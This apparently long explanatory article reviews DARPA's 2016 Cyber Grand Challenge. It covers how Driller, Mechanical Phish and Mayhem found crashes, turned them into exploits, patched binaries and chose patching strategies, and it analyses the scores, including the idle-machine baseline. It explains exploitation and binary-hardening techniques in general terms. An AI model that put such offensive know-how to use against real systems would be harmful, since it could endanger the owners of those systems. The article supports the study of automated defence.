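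In April 2017, in the mailing-list discussion *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), the security researcher Dave Aitel was still asking whether adding a solver made a fuzzer 10 per cent better or 1 per cent. On these programs, Driller, which adds a solver to the fuzzer AFL, produced nine more crashes than the 68 from fuzzing alone, an improvement of about 13 per cent. Driller had more hardware than the fuzzing run, but extra cores would hardly have helped AFL guess four-byte numbers.

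The solver mattered more in the 13 programs where it helped AFL get further. In those programs, AFL's first run found 28 per cent of all the steps between basic blocks discovered in the experiment. The solver found 15 per cent directly, and AFL found the remaining 57 per cent after it resumed. Solving a few checks let AFL reach large parts of the program, which it could then explore quickly.

The qualifier's top-scoring team had also crashed 77 programs. Stephens and colleagues caution that this comparison is only a rough guide, because the competitors had one attempt under time pressure, while the researchers could refine Driller as they developed it. Their own team's system had crashed only 42 in the qualifier.

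Michal Zalewski, who wrote AFL, raised a broader objection on the fuzzer's mailing list, replying to Eißfeldt (2016) in the thread *'Driller' tool uses AFL*. He thought DARPA's programs were probably a legitimate benchmark, but said that finding new bugs in heavily fuzzed real-world software would be stronger evidence. Stephens and colleagues considered the programs a serious test, with complex protocols and many possible inputs. Even so, the 77 crashes are limited evidence about other software, because a tool refined on one set of programs may do worse on another. The researchers did confirm that each crash was genuine by replaying it with DARPA's testing tools.

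## Mechanical Phish from crash to exploit to patch

In the final, a machine that found a crash then had to turn it into a proof, protect its own copy of the program, and decide when to submit its work. Mechanical Phish, which came third, is the easiest finalist to follow through these steps because its makers, Team Shellphish, released all of its code. No other finalist had done so by January 2017, when the team described the system.

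The team grew from 10 to 13 people during the contest, and each spent a little under three months on the system. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues estimated that it contained about 100,000 lines of code, including about 70,000 in angr, the team's toolkit for analysing binaries. DARPA gave each finalist 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores.

### From a crash to a proof

Mechanical Phish found crashes with Driller, the team's combination of fuzzing and symbolic execution, and passed them to two tools, PovFuzzer and Rex. These tools only had to establish which registers and parts of memory the input controlled at the moment of the crash, and whether some other input would set them to values the referee accepted. Neither tool attempted to identify the programming mistake behind the crash.

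PovFuzzer did this by trial and error. It ran the program repeatedly, changed one byte of the crashing input each time, and recorded how the registers changed. In the palindrome program, most of the 128 A's don't affect the address where the program crashes, but four supply that address. Once PovFuzzer had matched input bytes to the instruction pointer and a second register, it could write a Type 1 proof that filled those bytes with the values agreed with the referee. If the program crashed while reading from an address taken from the input, PovFuzzer substituted the address of the secret page and checked whether any of the page appeared in the output.

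This method was fast, but it worked only when input bytes reached the registers nearly unchanged. If the program multiplied the input first, changing single bytes revealed no usable pattern. The team kept PovFuzzer partly because it did not rely on angr and would still work if angr had a bug.

Rex followed the crashing input through the program symbolically, building a formula for each register and memory location in terms of the input. At the crash, it went through a list of known attack methods. Each method added its own conditions to the formulas, and a constraint solver looked for an input that satisfied them all. If a crash gave too little control for a proof of vulnerability, Rex could adjust the input so that the program kept running, perhaps to a more useful crash.

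The register values were set between the referee and the exploit only at run time, so Team Shellphish put a small constraint solver inside every proof to finish the calculation during the attack. The shortest proof was 226 lines of C and the longest 3,791, according to slides the team presented at DEF CON three days after the final.

The built-in solver also helped with programs that require the user to solve a problem. A program might print "6329*4291" and continue only if the reply is 27157739. The team had replaced all random numbers with constants during fuzzing, so the problem never changed. In the contest, each connection got a new problem. Mechanical Phish looked for conditions that tied the reply to a random number, and wrote proofs that read the problem and computed the answer.

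A third tool, Colorguard, handled flaws that leak secret data without causing a crash. It ran the program on an ordinary input and treated only the secret page as unknown. If the output depended on four consecutive secret bytes, Colorguard used the solver to check whether they could be calculated from the output alone. Searching the output for bytes from the secret page would have missed many leaks, because the programs tended to disguise the bytes by combining them with other values. Colorguard examined only inputs that the fuzzer had marked as interesting, since checking every input would have taken far too long. The team admits that this sometimes missed a leak.

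### Over 40 crashes, 15 exploits

Mechanical Phish could test both crashes and proofs, and it could run a proof in a simulator and then in a copy of DECREE before submitting it. Even so, most of its losses in attack came between finding a crash and producing a working exploit. Team Shellphish reports that the system found exploitable crashes in over 40 binaries during the final but produced exploits for only 15. Those 15 covered three-quarters of the 20 challenge sets in which any team proved a flaw. A challenge set can contain several binaries, so the crashes may have come from fewer than 40 sets, but the drop is still large.

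Mechanical Phish produced many proofs, but the reliable ones were concentrated on a few challenge sets. According to the DEF CON slides, the system generated 2,442 proofs, of which 1,709 worked every time. Those 1,709 covered only 14 challenge sets, an average of about 120 each.

One cause was an assertion accidentally left in PovFuzzer. An assertion halts a program if a condition the programmer assumed to be true is false. This one made PovFuzzer reject every challenge set with more than one binary. The fuzzer had been adapted to find crashes in these sets, but the team relied on PovFuzzer to turn the crashes into proofs, so Mechanical Phish could not exploit any of the sets.

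The team attributes the remaining losses to scheduling faults that it still had not identified five months later. It did know that its cluster software started tasks too slowly to keep up with the queue, which left some servers underused. It had discovered this a few days before the final and had time only for a workaround.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues think that Mechanical Phish would have left many crashes unexploited even if its own code had been free of errors. A human attacker often prepares a program before triggering its flaw, for example by using other features first to put the right data in the right place in memory. Rex started from a finished crash and could not add such preparation, so it depended on the fuzzer happening to find a crash with everything already in position. The fuzzer could detect that an input had reached new code, but nothing in the system measured whether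 memory was better arranged for an attack.

The flaws that all seven teams proved are consistent with this explanation. Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, wrote in *DARPA CGC Recap* that most were stack overflows, like the one in the palindrome program. He considered only one proof a legitimate case of corrupting the heap, the memory that a program allocates in pieces as it runs. Heap attacks usually need careful preparation, and they were especially hard in this contest because each program managed its heap in a way that was new to the machines.

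### How Patcherex rewrote binaries

Patcherex, the patching tool, applied the same general protections to every program, whether or not Mechanical Phish had found a crash or produced a proof of vulnerability. The team had also planned targeted patches, but lacked the people to finish them and worried about replacing the same program too often.

Mechanical Phish protected against stack overflows mainly by scrambling return addresses. When a patched program started, it picked a random number, which it combined with each return address before storing it on the stack. It reversed the operation before using the address. The patch left the original bug in place, so an overflow in the palindrome program would still overwrite the stored value, but unscrambling would turn the attacker's chosen address into an unpredictable one, and the program would normally crash. A patch that still allowed this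 crash would have failed in the qualifier but was good enough in the final.

Another protection checked outgoing data and blocked any four consecutive bytes of the secret page. This stopped simple leaks but would presumably have missed the disguised ones that Colorguard was built to find. Other protections shifted the stack by a random distance or checked the destination of certain jumps.

This extra code made the programs slower and increased their memory use, and the referee penalised both. The team discovered that DARPA had compiled most of the programs without optimisation, which leaves many needless instructions in a binary. Patcherex removed some of them, which often offset all the overhead of the protections.

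Inserting code into a finished binary is difficult because instructions refer to each other by address, and adding anything in the middle moves everything after it. Patcherex had two ways of handling this. The slower one left the original code in place and inserted jumps to new code elsewhere, which jumped back when it finished. The faster one converted the whole binary back into assembly language, a readable form of processor instructions, added the new code, and rebuilt the program. To do this, Patcherex had to distinguish numbers that were addresses and needed updating from those that were ordinary values, and a mistake could break the program.

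Patcherex built up to three versions of each program: one with jumps, one reassembled, and one both reassembled and optimised. Mechanical Phish submitted the optimised version whenever it could because it was likely to score best on performance, though it was also the most likely to be broken. Before submission, the system checked only that the program did not crash on a few fixed inputs, such as the letter B or several blank lines.

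The team had tested its patches on the programs DARPA had already released, recompiled with many different settings. Fewer than 2 per cent of the patched programs broke or fell below 85 per cent of full performance, which gave the team reason to think its approach was safe, but the patches did much worse in the final.

| Result in the final | Number |
|---|---|
| Challenge sets played | 82 |
| Challenge sets patched | 78 |
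| Patches withdrawn because they broke the program | 10 |
| Patches withdrawn because they slowed the program too much | 7 |
| Patches not withdrawn for either reason | 61 |

The 17 withdrawals amount to 22 per cent of the patches, and some of the withdrawn patches were probably sound. Price and colleagues describe an unnamed machine, apparently Mechanical Phish, that wrongly attributed a slowdown to its patches when an unrelated service had caused it. Team Shellphish dates such an episode to round 39, when Mechanical Phish patched a program labelled NRFIN_00066. The performance of all its other patched services then dropped for two rounds, and it restored the original binaries.

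fuzyll's round-by-round table in *the only winning move* (2016) shows how much this cost. In rounds 40 to 42 Mechanical Phish scored 1,048, 1,160 and 1,600 points, while Jima, a machine that finished well below it, scored about 2,900 each time. The difference over the three rounds was 4,890 points. By round 42 the measured slowdown had passed, and the 1,300 points missing in that round are what six or seven services would lose by being down for replacement. If the team counted those restorations among its 17 withdrawals, over a third of the patches it withdrew may have been working properly.

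### Ten hours without an operator

The team expected the final to last about ten hours, with nobody allowed to touch the machine, so it divided Mechanical Phish into small components that communicated only through a shared database called Farnsworth. Ambassador exchanged information with the referee. Meister selected the analyses to run on the servers, and Scriba selected the proofs and patches to submit.

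With this arrangement, almost any component could stop and restart on another server without losing its work. The database was an exception, so the team kept five copies on separate servers. In tests, according to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, Mechanical Phish continued to exploit and patch programs with up to two-thirds of its servers offline.

The faults that hurt Mechanical Phish in the final left components running but doing the wrong thing, and restarting them would not have helped. The assertion in PovFuzzer was one example. Another was the component that collected network traffic for analysis, which downloaded the entire recording every minute instead of just the latest part. The recording soon became too large to process within the time limit, so Mechanical Phish analysed no traffic after the first 15 rounds. The fuzzer lost a useful source of starting inputs, since the pollers'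 requests exercised features deep inside each program and rivals' attacks could lead straight to the flaws.

There was also a race condition, an error that depends on which of two components acts first. The patch-selection component sometimes treated a round as still in progress after it had ended. The system then submitted a second version of a patch it had just submitted, and the service went down for another round. Mechanical Phish submitted binaries 107 times. Its 78 patches and 17 withdrawals would account for 95 of those submissions, so the race condition may have caused about a dozen.

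An operator watching the screen might well have spotted these problems. The practice games against DARPA's sparring partner were unlikely to reveal them, because the traffic backlog took 15 rounds to become fatal and each game ended long before that. One unannounced game started while the database was offline, so team members launched the components by hand and kept the records on paper.

The team accepts some of the blame. It connected the components only at the last minute. Its slides show that it was still changing the code shortly before midnight on 2 August, about 15 hours before it lost access to the machine. Team Shellphish describes the database as the only component it had tested reasonably well, and those tests covered 69 per cent of the database code.

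### When a patch is worth its downtime

Under the referee's formula, a team lost 200 points to the downtime for a patch if nobody was attacking the service, and a working patch saved 100 points for each round of exploitation it prevented. A patch submitted before any attack therefore had to prevent more than two such rounds to improve the team's score.

The team's own successful attacks do not change this threshold. If the team is exploiting all six opponents, every figure doubles, so the downtime loses the team 400 points and each prevented exploitation saves it 200.

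A patch that slows the program has to prevent more exploitation to be worthwhile. In the final, a challenge set stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average. The original binary ran for at least the first two, and the service was down for the third, which left 14 rounds with the patch. If the patch reduced availability by 5 per cent, the service lost 10 points per round, or 140 in total. Downtime brought the total loss to 340 points, so the patch had to prevent about 3.4 rounds of exploitation to break even.

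A machine that patches every service also loses points on patches for services that nobody exploits. The more of these services there are, the more points each useful patch has to save to make up for those losses. The table shows how many rounds of exploitation a patch must prevent, on average, on each service that rivals do exploit.

| Share of challenge sets that rivals exploit | Patch has no effect on availability | Patch costs 5% of availability |
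|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 3.4 |
| 70%, as the team assumed | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 24%, as in the final | 8.2 | 13.9 |

Under the team's assumption, patching everything looked sensible because an exploit found early could easily run for five rounds. But exploits appeared against only 20 of the 82 challenge sets, so a slightly slow patch had to prevent exploitation in almost all of the 14 rounds it ran to be worthwhile. This calculation also assumes that patches always work, though rivals still exploited Mechanical Phish on 12 sets.

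The 70 per cent came from the qualifier, where teams had crashed about that share of the programs. The final required exploits, and many of Mechanical Phish's crashes never became exploits. Team Shellphish had another reason to believe the figure, because its system had exploited a similar share of DARPA's sample programs in practice sessions. In the final it exploited 15 of 82 programs, or 18 per cent. The tests of its patches had been just as misleading, and the failure rate rose from under 2 per cent in testing to 22 per cent in the final. In both cases the team had measured its tools on programs available during development, and the tools did much worse on new ones.

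### Choosing to patch everything

The team considered patching a service only when somebody was exploiting it, which it thought was the best strategy in principle. But Mechanical Phish could not reliably detect when this happened. The referee reported when a team's programs crashed, but not every crash meant a successful exploit, and an attacker could steal secret data without causing a crash. Replaying the recorded traffic to look for attacks was also difficult, because many programs behaved differently each time. The traffic backlog would have made this impossible after 15 rounds anyway.

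An alternative was to patch a service once Mechanical Phish had its own exploit for it. If it had found one, rivals of similar ability probably had too, or could copy the attack when they received it. The rule relied on whether Mechanical Phish had a working exploit, which it could always check, because it could not determine whether its rivals had one.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that the team was still undecided about patching a few hours before the start. It chose to patch everything because its patches seemed to work well. Mechanical Phish would submit a patch in a challenge set's second round, or wait one more round if it had an exploit ready, so that the exploit could run first. If the referee's scores for the patch were too low, it would restore the original and never patch that service again.

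The effect appeared almost immediately. Ten challenge sets were in play when the final began, and the first patches for them took services down in round 2. Mechanical Phish scored 850 points in that round, while Mayhem scored 2,631. Mechanical Phish kept patching this way all day, although far fewer services were being exploited than its team had assumed. Its rule could not revise the 70 per cent figure, and the people who had chosen it could not intervene.

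Some members of the team later worked on this problem with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In *How Shall We Play a Game?*, Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017) observe that people with automated tools for finding, exploiting and patching flaws still devise strategy by hand, and that this is a bottleneck in practice. They propose using game theory to support these decisions.

### What other patching rules would have scored

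The team estimated that it lost about 17,000 points to the rounds of downtime after its submissions, more than the 15,590 points by which it finished behind Mayhem. Some patches were worth having, so not all of the downtime was avoidable, and the team therefore recalculated its score under different rules.

| Patching rule | Score | Change | Place against the actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what happened) | 254,452 | – | Third |
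| Never patch | 267,065 | +12,613 | Second |
| Patch only after attacking | 271,506 | +17,054 | First |

For the never-patch rule, Team Shellphish assumed that once any team had launched an exploit against anyone on a challenge set, that exploit would also succeed against Mechanical Phish in the same round and every later one. This assumption is harsh because real attackers sometimes failed or stopped. It may still have missed some attacks, since a rival could have held back an exploit that no longer worked on anybody's patched programs. For the rule of patching after attacking, the team delayed each patch until its own exploit had been launched and gave the patch the same availability scores it had received in the real final.

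Both calculations compare the new score with the scores rivals actually got. But if Mechanical Phish had left more services unpatched, rivals would have exploited it more often and earned more points. Under the scoring formula, one additional victim could earn an attacker up to 33 points per set-round. Patching after attacking would have put Mechanical Phish only 1,464 points ahead of Mayhem, so Mayhem could have closed the gap with about 44 additional set-rounds of successful attacks.

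The calculated first place is therefore much less certain than the finding that the team patched too much. In the never-patch calculation, the team leads second-placed Xandra by 5,029 points. Price and colleagues, who had no stake in the result, also concluded that patching in response to attacks would have scored higher. An exploit that hit all six opponents for ten rounds was worth 2,000 points to a team whose own service was safe, so changing the patching rule would have gained as many points as eight or nine more such exploits. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues point out that the best rule was much harder to choose beforehand, when nobody knew how many programs the machines could exploit.

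## Mayhem's win and the score for doing nothing

Mayhem won the final even though it patched only 10 binaries and stopped working around the middle of the contest. Its builders spent the rest of the contest believing they had lost. Mechanical Phish patched 78 of the 82 challenge sets but came third.

Mayhem grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University on tools that find flaws in finished programs, led by David Brumley, who also runs the company ForAllSecure. His paper *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes an early trial on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that opened a command shell. That is fewer than 2 exploits per 100 bugs, so the steep drop from crashes to exploits, which hurt Mechanical Phish, also occurred with Mayhem.

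### Fuzzing and symbolic execution in parallel

Like Driller, Mayhem combined a fuzzer with a symbolic executor and passed inputs between them. It ran the two at the same time, according to Brumley's 2019 IEEE Spectrum article, *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*. After a crash, Mayhem also explored the nearby code, on the theory that it probably contained other bugs.

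By Brumley's count, fuzzing found 67 per cent of Mayhem's bugs in the contest and symbolic execution found 33 per cent. The count credits whichever method produced the final crash. Suppose the palindrome program had required a four-byte password before reading the line of text. The solver would have supplied the password, the fuzzer would have crashed the program with a line that was too long, and the bug would have been counted as the fuzzer's. Brumley says this happened often, so the 33 per cent understates what symbolic execution contributed.

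The split also can't show how many bugs Mayhem would have missed without the solver. Measuring that requires switching the solver off and counting again. The Driller paper reports such a test, in which fuzzing alone produced 68 of Driller's 77 crashes.

### Ten patches

Mayhem repaired programs in two ways. The first was hardening, which added general protections, as Mechanical Phish did. One such protection is a stack canary, a value that the program stores beside the return address and checks before using the address. In the palindrome program, the line of A's would overwrite the canary before reaching the return address, and the program would detect the change and stop. The second was targeted patching, which added a safety check to the code where Mayhem had found a particular bug.

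As soon as a new binary arrived, Mayhem began generating regression tests, which are recorded examples of how the original program behaves. It replayed them on each patched version to check whether anything had broken or slowed down, and used the results to pick the best version. Mechanical Phish tried only a few fixed inputs on its patches before submitting them.

Mayhem did not submit every good patch it had. A set of decision rules, which IEEE Spectrum calls an expert system, determined when a repair was worth the round of downtime. If a patch made the program 5 per cent slower or larger, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless somebody seemed to be attacking it.

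In *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast that ForAllSecure produced, the team's leader, Alex Rebert, described the warning signs of an attack to the host, Robert Vamosi. One was a report that Mayhem's own copy of a service had crashed. Another was how quickly Mayhem had found the bug itself. If it found one within seconds, its rivals probably would too, so it patched. Team Shellphish later calculated that a similar rule, patching after attacking, would have put Mechanical Phish first.

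Mayhem also sent inputs meant to trick its rivals into patching needlessly. When it had an input that crashed a program but could not turn the crash into an exploit, it sent the input anyway, because a rival might mistake the crash for an attack and shut down its own service to repair it. The rival could lose 200 points this way, at no risk to Mayhem's own score.

### The failure in mid-match

Before the public show began, the team noticed the problem while looking through network traffic that DARPA had released. Mayhem had sent nothing in one round. It was built to send something every round, even if only a fake exploit to confuse its opponents, so something had to be wrong. It sent nothing in the next rounds either, although the machine was still drawing plenty of power.

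The team asked DARPA to let it restart Mayhem. DARPA paused the game, checked its own equipment, found nothing wrong with it and refused. Walker explained that DARPA had to let Mayhem be an autonomous system, and "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail".

ForAllSecure never established the cause. Tyler told Vamosi that, from what the officials said, Mayhem had been submitting work for rounds that were already over, such as round 58 during round 60, and the referee rejected it. Data was coming in faster than Mayhem could process it. One theory was a failing disk in the main database machine. Ned thought some fault appeared only after a certain length of time, and the team had never run the system that long. Mechanical Phish's analysis of network traffic had failed in much the same way after 15 rounds. DARPA's practice games, which usually lasted about five rounds, were too short to expose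 either fault.

Accounts differ on when Mayhem stopped. IEEE Spectrum says it stopped after round 40, while Team Shellphish says it captured its last flag in round 49. fuzyll says Mayhem did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds, and Computerworld's *Mayhem wins $2M first prize* says it was disabled for most of the last 30.

The round-by-round scores suggest that these accounts describe stages of one decline. After round 37, Mayhem never again scored more in a round than a machine that did nothing would have. In round 49 it scored exactly 100 points less than the idle machine, which is the penalty for taking an exploited service down for a patch, so it was probably still submitting something in round 48. For the next 21 rounds it often fell a few points short, as it would with a slightly slow patch in place. In all 24 rounds from 71 to 94, its score exactly matched the idle machine's.

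### Seven scores

The table combines the final scores with Team Shellphish's count of attacks. A flag here stands for a successful exploit.

| Machine | Final score | Flags captured | Challenge sets it exploited | Challenge sets on which rivals exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 |
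| Rubeus | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 |

Mayhem was a strong attacker in the first 49 rounds. It exploited 10 challenge sets, more than any other machine, though Mechanical Phish captured more flags in that time. Mayhem's attacks then faltered, and over the whole contest it captured fewer flags than any machine except Jima.

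Mayhem built its lead early. It was 8,829 points ahead of Xandra after round 37 and finished 8,006 ahead, so Xandra gained only 823 points on it in the last 58 rounds, when Mayhem was mostly or entirely idle. The other five machines fell further behind Mayhem over those rounds, including Galactica, which captured 333 of its 392 flags after round 49.

Rebert explained that few services were under attack by then, so leaving them unpatched was close to the best available strategy. He wasn't sure whether attacks had dropped off because the programs had changed or because Mayhem itself was no longer attacking. The published data confirm the drop. Somebody had a working exploit in 25 per cent of the set-rounds in the first 38 rounds and in 14 per cent in the remaining 58.

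### Four exploited sets beat fifteen

Xandra finished 7,584 points ahead of Mechanical Phish, although it exploited four challenge sets and Mechanical Phish exploited fifteen. Jack Davidson of the University of Virginia, a member of the team that built Xandra, ranks the machines on each part of the score in his slides, *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (2017). He places Xandra first for security, second for availability and fourth for attack, and Mechanical Phish second for security, fifth for availability and first for attack. Mayhem, the overall winner, was first for availability but sixth for both security and attack.

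Xandra reached first place in security while devoting 80 per cent of its computing resources to attack and 10 per cent to defence. Its main protection against overflows placed a harmless one-byte instruction after every call as a marker. Before a function returned, added code checked for this marker at the return address and stopped the program if it was missing. In the palindrome program, the address made of A's would fail the check. An attacker could still send the program to another marked place, but would have far fewer places to choose from. Xandra used formal methods to prove that certain jumps were already safe and left those unprotected, which kept the patched programs fast.

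Davidson reports that a rival got past Xandra's defences in only one set-round (one challenge set in one round). Rivals exploited Xandra's copies in 61 set-rounds in total, so nearly all of those attacks must have hit programs that Xandra had not yet protected. Team Shellphish guessed that Xandra could detect exploitation and patched a program only after detecting it.

Davidson also calculated how many points each machine gained or lost by defending itself, apparently in comparison with leaving the original programs running.

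| Machine | On challenge sets nobody exploited | On challenge sets somebody exploited | Net effect of defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | −477 | +8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | −25,308 | +13,162 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | −10,901 | +473 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | −25,385 | +8,188 | −17,197 |
| Jima | −10,903 | +244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | −27,971 | +3,280 | −24,690 |

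Only Mayhem and Xandra gained points overall by defending, and they finished first and second. Xandra and Mechanical Phish gained similar amounts by defending services that were exploited. But on services that nobody exploited, Mechanical Phish lost 11,867 points more than Xandra, which is more than the gap between their final scores.

Rubeus lost points because of one of its own patches. According to Computerworld, the patch repaired a flaw that a competitor had found, but it used so much processor time that Rubeus's other services slowed down too. Rubeus later withdrew it. The article does not give the round, but this was probably the slump in rounds 27 to 29, when Rubeus scored 3,099 points in total and an idle machine would have scored 8,400. That shortfall was almost twice the 2,693-point gap between Rubeus and third place.

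DARPA counted 421 replacement binaries in the final, according to Kerner's (2016) report from the press conference afterwards, *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem*. Just over half came from Galactica, which finished fifth, and Mechanical Phish, which finished third.

### What an idle machine would have scored

The day after the final, a Twitter account in Mayhem's name joked that the only winning move seemed to be not to play. To test this, fuzyll used DARPA's data to calculate what a machine would have scored if it had connected to the referee and then done nothing.

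Under the scoring formula, an idle machine earns 200 points per challenge set per round, or 100 if a competitor exploits its copy. fuzyll assumed that any exploit that worked on a real competitor would also have worked on the idle machine. At least one competitor had a working exploit in 259 of the final's 1,422 set-rounds, or 18 per cent.

1,422 × 200 − 259 × 100 = 258,500

Team Shellphish calculated that a machine that did nothing would have scored 255,678 points and finished third, 1,226 points ahead of Mechanical Phish. It got this result even while assuming, as in its never-patch calculation, that attacks never stopped once they had begun.

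Mayhem's failure was an unplanned test of fuzyll's assumption. Mayhem was idle in the 24 rounds from 71 to 94, and its score was exactly what his method predicts. Every exploit that worked on any other system in those rounds seems to have worked on Mayhem too.

Some exploits may be missing from the data, which would make the idle machine's estimated score too high. If a machine found an exploit after all its opponents had patched the flaw, the exploit would have failed against them, or the machine might have held it back. Neither case would appear in the data, but an idle machine would still have been vulnerable. Team Shellphish doubted that there were many such cases, because Mayhem patched so few binaries that an exploit would nearly always have worked against at least one machine. The idle machine's third place is not very secure, though. On fuzyll's figures, 41 more exploited set-rounds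 would have dropped it behind Mechanical Phish, and on Team Shellphish's figures, 13 would have. An exploited challenge set accounted for 13 set-rounds on average, so one to four additional sets could have changed the result.

The calculation is also biased in the other direction, because it adds the idle machine as an eighth player facing the exploits of all seven competitors, whereas each real competitor faced only six attackers. If an idle machine had taken Mayhem's place, for example, no machine would have faced Mayhem's exploits.

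Only Mayhem and Xandra scored more than the idle machine's 258,500. Mayhem beat it by 11,542 points, and over four-fifths of that lead came in rounds 9 to 23. Mayhem's attacks account for at most about 6,200 points of the lead, because it captured 187 flags and each earned no more than 33 points. The rest came from being exploited less. Rivals exploited Mayhem's copies in 160 set-rounds, 99 fewer than they would have exploited the idle machine's. At 100 points each, this saved 9,900 points, but Mayhem lost between 1,000 and 2,000 to the downtime of ten patches. The net gain of 7,900 to 8,900 is close to the 8,372 points that Davidson credits to Mayhem's defence, though Mayhem was itself the only attacker in some of the 99 set-rounds.

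### Why nobody could score 568,800

fuzyll compared these scores with a theoretical maximum of 568,800, which is 400 points in each of the 1,422 set-rounds. Mayhem covered 3.7 per cent of the distance from the idle machine's score to that maximum. This sounds dismal, but the maximum was out of reach. No exploit could run in a challenge set's first round, so even a perfect machine would have lost 200 points on each of the 82 sets, which lowers its ceiling to 552,400.

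It was also impossible for all seven to score well at once, because one machine's successful attack is another machine's security failure. Suppose that in some round *m* of the seven copies of a service are safe, and that every machine exploits all the unsafe copies except its own. A machine with a safe copy then scores 200 × (1 + (7 − *m*)/6), and a machine with an unsafe copy scores 100 × (1 + (6 − *m*)/6). Adding up all seven gives:

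combined score = (100/6) × (84 + 7*m* − *m*²)

The total is highest, at 1,600 points or about 229 per machine, when three or four copies are safe. At that rate, the average score over the whole final would have been about 325,000. If one machine earns the full 400 points, none of the others can earn more than 183.

If all seven machines had been idle, none would have been exploited, and each would have scored 284,400, more than Mayhem's winning total. Instead, the seven averaged about 252,600. Some of this loss came from the scoring rules, under which an attacker gained at most 33 points from a victim that lost 100 or more. The machines lost the rest by taking services down to patch them or by slowing them.

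### A badly designed game or a hard problem

The objection to the game is that it awarded 200 points for any program that nobody had exploited. On the 62 challenge sets where no machine proved a flaw, a machine that ignored the planted flaw therefore outscored one that repaired it and lost a round to downtime. An idle machine would have come third in the 2016 final. It would have come last in the 2015 qualifier, where an unchanged program scored zero.

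fuzyll, who thought the design sound, blamed the machines and the difficulty of the problem. On this reading, the idle machine's score was high because its opponents could attack so little. If they had had working exploits in 70 per cent of the set-rounds, the share of programs that Team Shellphish had expected to be exploitable, the same formula would have given it 184,860 points. With a working exploit in every set-round it would have scored 142,200.

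fuzyll is right that the formula would have punished idleness if the attackers had been better, and 18 per cent is a useful measure of how rarely seven of the best machines of 2016 could exploit these programs. The score says much less about how well they could repair them, because on three-quarters of the challenge sets no working exploit ever tested the repairs.

DARPA nevertheless regarded the final as a success. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker calls it "clear proof of principle" that machine-speed defence is possible, and compares it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which also did not go very far. The scores are consistent with this modest claim, because a single good patch made without human help is enough to prove the principle. Davidson also judged that the contest had shown automated defence to be achievable,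 but noted that the machines had missed many flaws.

### Old flaws, re-created

DARPA's best evidence for its claim was a group of six challenge sets modelled on famous flaws, which it called rematches. It wanted to find out whether a machine could have repaired each flaw, had such machines existed at the time.

One flaw in the contest was based on SQL Slammer, a worm that disabled 75,000 computers in under ten minutes in 2003. Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reports that six of the seven machines patched the flaw and six proved it could be exploited. Six also patched a re-creation of Heartbleed, but only one proved it could be exploited, and all of this work took minutes.

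The Slammer result is stronger than the Heartbleed result. Six machines attacked the Slammer program, so a patch that survived had passed a serious test. A patch for the Heartbleed program faced at most one machine's exploit. At least five of the six machines that patched it had no proof of the flaw, so they may well have applied general protections without locating it.

General protections have failed against a real flaw. According to *CROMU 00095*, Cromulence's description of another contest program it wrote, the program imitates MS08-067, a Windows flaw from 2008. Microsoft had compiled the affected code with protection against stack overflows, but unusual features of the flaw let attackers get around it.

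The hardest rematch was crackaddr, a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that the researcher Mark Dowd found in 2002 by reading the code. The flawed function copies an email address into a buffer and tracks where it must stop. It mishandles brackets, so each opening round bracket followed by a closing one moves the stopping point one byte too far. One pair does no harm, but enough pairs in a long enough address move the stopping point past the end of the buffer. In 2011 the researcher Thomas Dullien, known as Halvar Flake, presented the flaw as a challenge to people who build analysis tools, because a tool that reasons about the program has to track how many times the loop has run and how many brackets it has read.

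A commentator at the final called the flaw "the Everest of program analysis". In Communications of the ACM, Walker said that one of the machines had found it, reached it and proved it. Sources disagree about which machine did so. Kerner, in *DARPA’s Machine Challenge Solves CrackAddr Puzzle*, wrote that Mayhem had helped to solve it. The security blogger mechanicalnull, who examined the contest's later analysis in more detail, says that several machines tried and only Mechanical Phish succeeded.

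He adds that Mechanical Phish probably found crackaddr by fuzzing. Dullien's challenge concerned symbolic execution and similar methods, and a fuzzer can avoid the difficulty. AFL, the fuzzer that every finalist used, records roughly how many times a program repeats each step, grouping the counts into bands that double in size. An input with more brackets can therefore count as new behaviour, so AFL keeps it and adds more brackets.

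mechanicalnull tested this on a laptop, using a newer version of AFL and a single processor core. Dullien's shortened version of the function crashed in under three minutes. When he doubled either the size of the buffer or the safety margin at its end, the fuzzer found nothing in 24 hours. On DARPA's version it first got stuck at the program's text commands. He gave it a list of words taken from the binary, after which one run found nothing in about six hours and another crashed the program within about an hour. Crackaddr, then, is hard to reason about but can be fairly easy to hit by guessing, if the sizes happen to be right and the fuzzer is lucky. Mechanical Phish did also have to turn its crash into an exploit that the referee accepted.

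According to the Department of Defense's *DARPA*, Walker told the audience that the bugs the machines had found were impressive but less complex than real ones, and that the machines used enormous computing power to examine small example services.

The machines also found flaws that nobody had planted. Nextgov's *Highlights from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) credits one team with discovering an unintended vulnerability, and Communications of the ACM reports that machines found and defended against such flaws. The referee could score these flaws like any others because it evaluated a proof only by its effect.

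## Mayhem against fourteen human teams at DEF CON

The organisers of DEF CON's contest announced in August 2015 that the winner of DARPA's final would play in theirs. In June 2016 Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016) told the human teams that everyone would use the interface DARPA had designed for machines, and that there would also be a version for people. The organisers formally invited Mayhem at DARPA's awards ceremony on 5 August, and the match began the same day.

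### A human contest in a machine's format
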